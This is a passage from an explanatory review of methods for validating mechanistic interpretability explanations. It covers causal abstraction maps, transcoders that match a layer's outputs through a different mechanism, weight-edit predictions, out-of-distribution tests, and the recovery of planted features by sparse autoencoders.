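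*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes early philosophical theories in which a physical system implements a computation if some mapping connects its states to those of the computation. "Triviality" arguments convinced many philosophers that this condition was too permissive.

### Narrowing the choice

Most studies allow only linear maps, which avoids the result of Sutter and colleagues. But this assumes features are linear, so it would miss an onion representation. Allowing nonlinear maps brings back the risk that the map, rather than the network, performs the computation, and Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to balance a map's complexity against its accuracy. They call this the non-linear representation dilemma. In one of their experiments, the maps needed for perfect interchange accuracy became simpler as language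 models trained. This suggests a partial solution, because a simple map that fits a trained network but not a random one probably reflects something the network learned.

Testing a map on new inputs can reveal that it has merely memorized its examples. This test helps only if the new inputs are different enough for rival explanations to predict different results. Geiger and colleagues also argue that researchers should study questions about implementation in connection with generalization and prediction.

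Another reply is to prefer short descriptions. Ayonrinde and Jaburi regard good explanations as compressions that help people understand a phenomenon. If we count the map as part of the description, a map that does most of the computation makes the description long. But Méloux and colleagues found that simplicity did not single out one explanation in their networks, and they doubt that one extra node is a good reason to reject an algorithm. They also consider accepting several explanations if each helps people predict or control the network. Accepting several may be enough for practical purposes, but it doesn't establish which mechanism the network uses.

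### Substitutes with a different mechanism

A transcoder can match an MLP layer's outputs without working the same way. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, demonstrates this with a layer that takes the absolute value of each input number, using two neurons per number:

|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

A transcoder trained on random inputs learned almost exactly these neurons. Olah then made about 5% of the training inputs identical, with ones in the first three positions and zeros elsewhere. The transcoder learned an additional latent that detects this input and writes the whole output at once, although no neuron in the original layer detects it. Training for sparsity encourages the additional latent because it replaces three active latents with one.

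Small changes to the input reveal the difference. In the original layer, each output number depends only on the input number in the same position, but in the transcoder, near the repeated input, changing one of the three 1s also changes the outputs for the other two. Olah therefore added a penalty for differences between the Jacobians of the transcoder and the layer. This removed the memorizing latent but left some of the ordinary latents slightly wrong. The note is informal and preliminary, and Olah doesn't recommend matching the Jacobian perfectly in real models, where superposition probably adds many small effects that a transcoder shouldn't copy.

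*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* reports another kind of mismatch in a toy network of logic gates whose mechanism is known. Cross-layer transcoders have latents that can write to several later layers. In this network, the transcoders could replace a multi-step computation with a sum of one-step computations that produced the same behavior.

### Predictions that a wrong explanation would miss

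Predicting the effect of a weight edit is a demanding test only if the explanation determines the edit in advance. ROME doesn't meet this condition, because it searches for a change that produces the desired answer. Makelov and colleagues show that patching along one direction is roughly equivalent to a rank-one weight edit, so an edit like ROME's can also work by activating a pathway the model doesn't normally use. This may explain why Hase and colleagues could edit facts in layers where causal tracing had not located them. Swapping the write directions for "np" and "pd" was a better test because the decomposition specified the edit.

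Unusual inputs can distinguish between explanations that make the same predictions on ordinary inputs. *Using mechanistic interpretability to find in-distribution failure in toy transformer* compares two small models with similar losses on ordinary test data, 1.24 and 1.40. On one kind of sequence outside the training distribution, their losses were 0.73 and 6.42. An explanation that accounts only for the ordinary data could therefore be badly wrong about one of the models. The explanations of line breaking and the bracket circuit passed tests on unusual inputs, which used "@@" and long nested lists, respectively.

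Researchers can also plant a known mechanism or set of features and see whether a method recovers it. Korznikov and colleagues generated activations from 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time, and gave each autoencoder the correct number of latents and correct sparsity. When all features were equally common, an autoencoder that keeps a fixed number of latents for each input recovered 99.9% of them. A version that lets this number vary between inputs recovered only three, although it explained about 67% of the variance.

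When feature frequencies varied more realistically, the best design recovered 43% of the features and the other three recovered 7–9%, almost all of them among the most common. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance, so comparing their reconstructions would not show which had recovered more of the planted features. The features in this test were also independent, and Korznikov and colleagues expect the correlations between features in real networks to make recovery harder.
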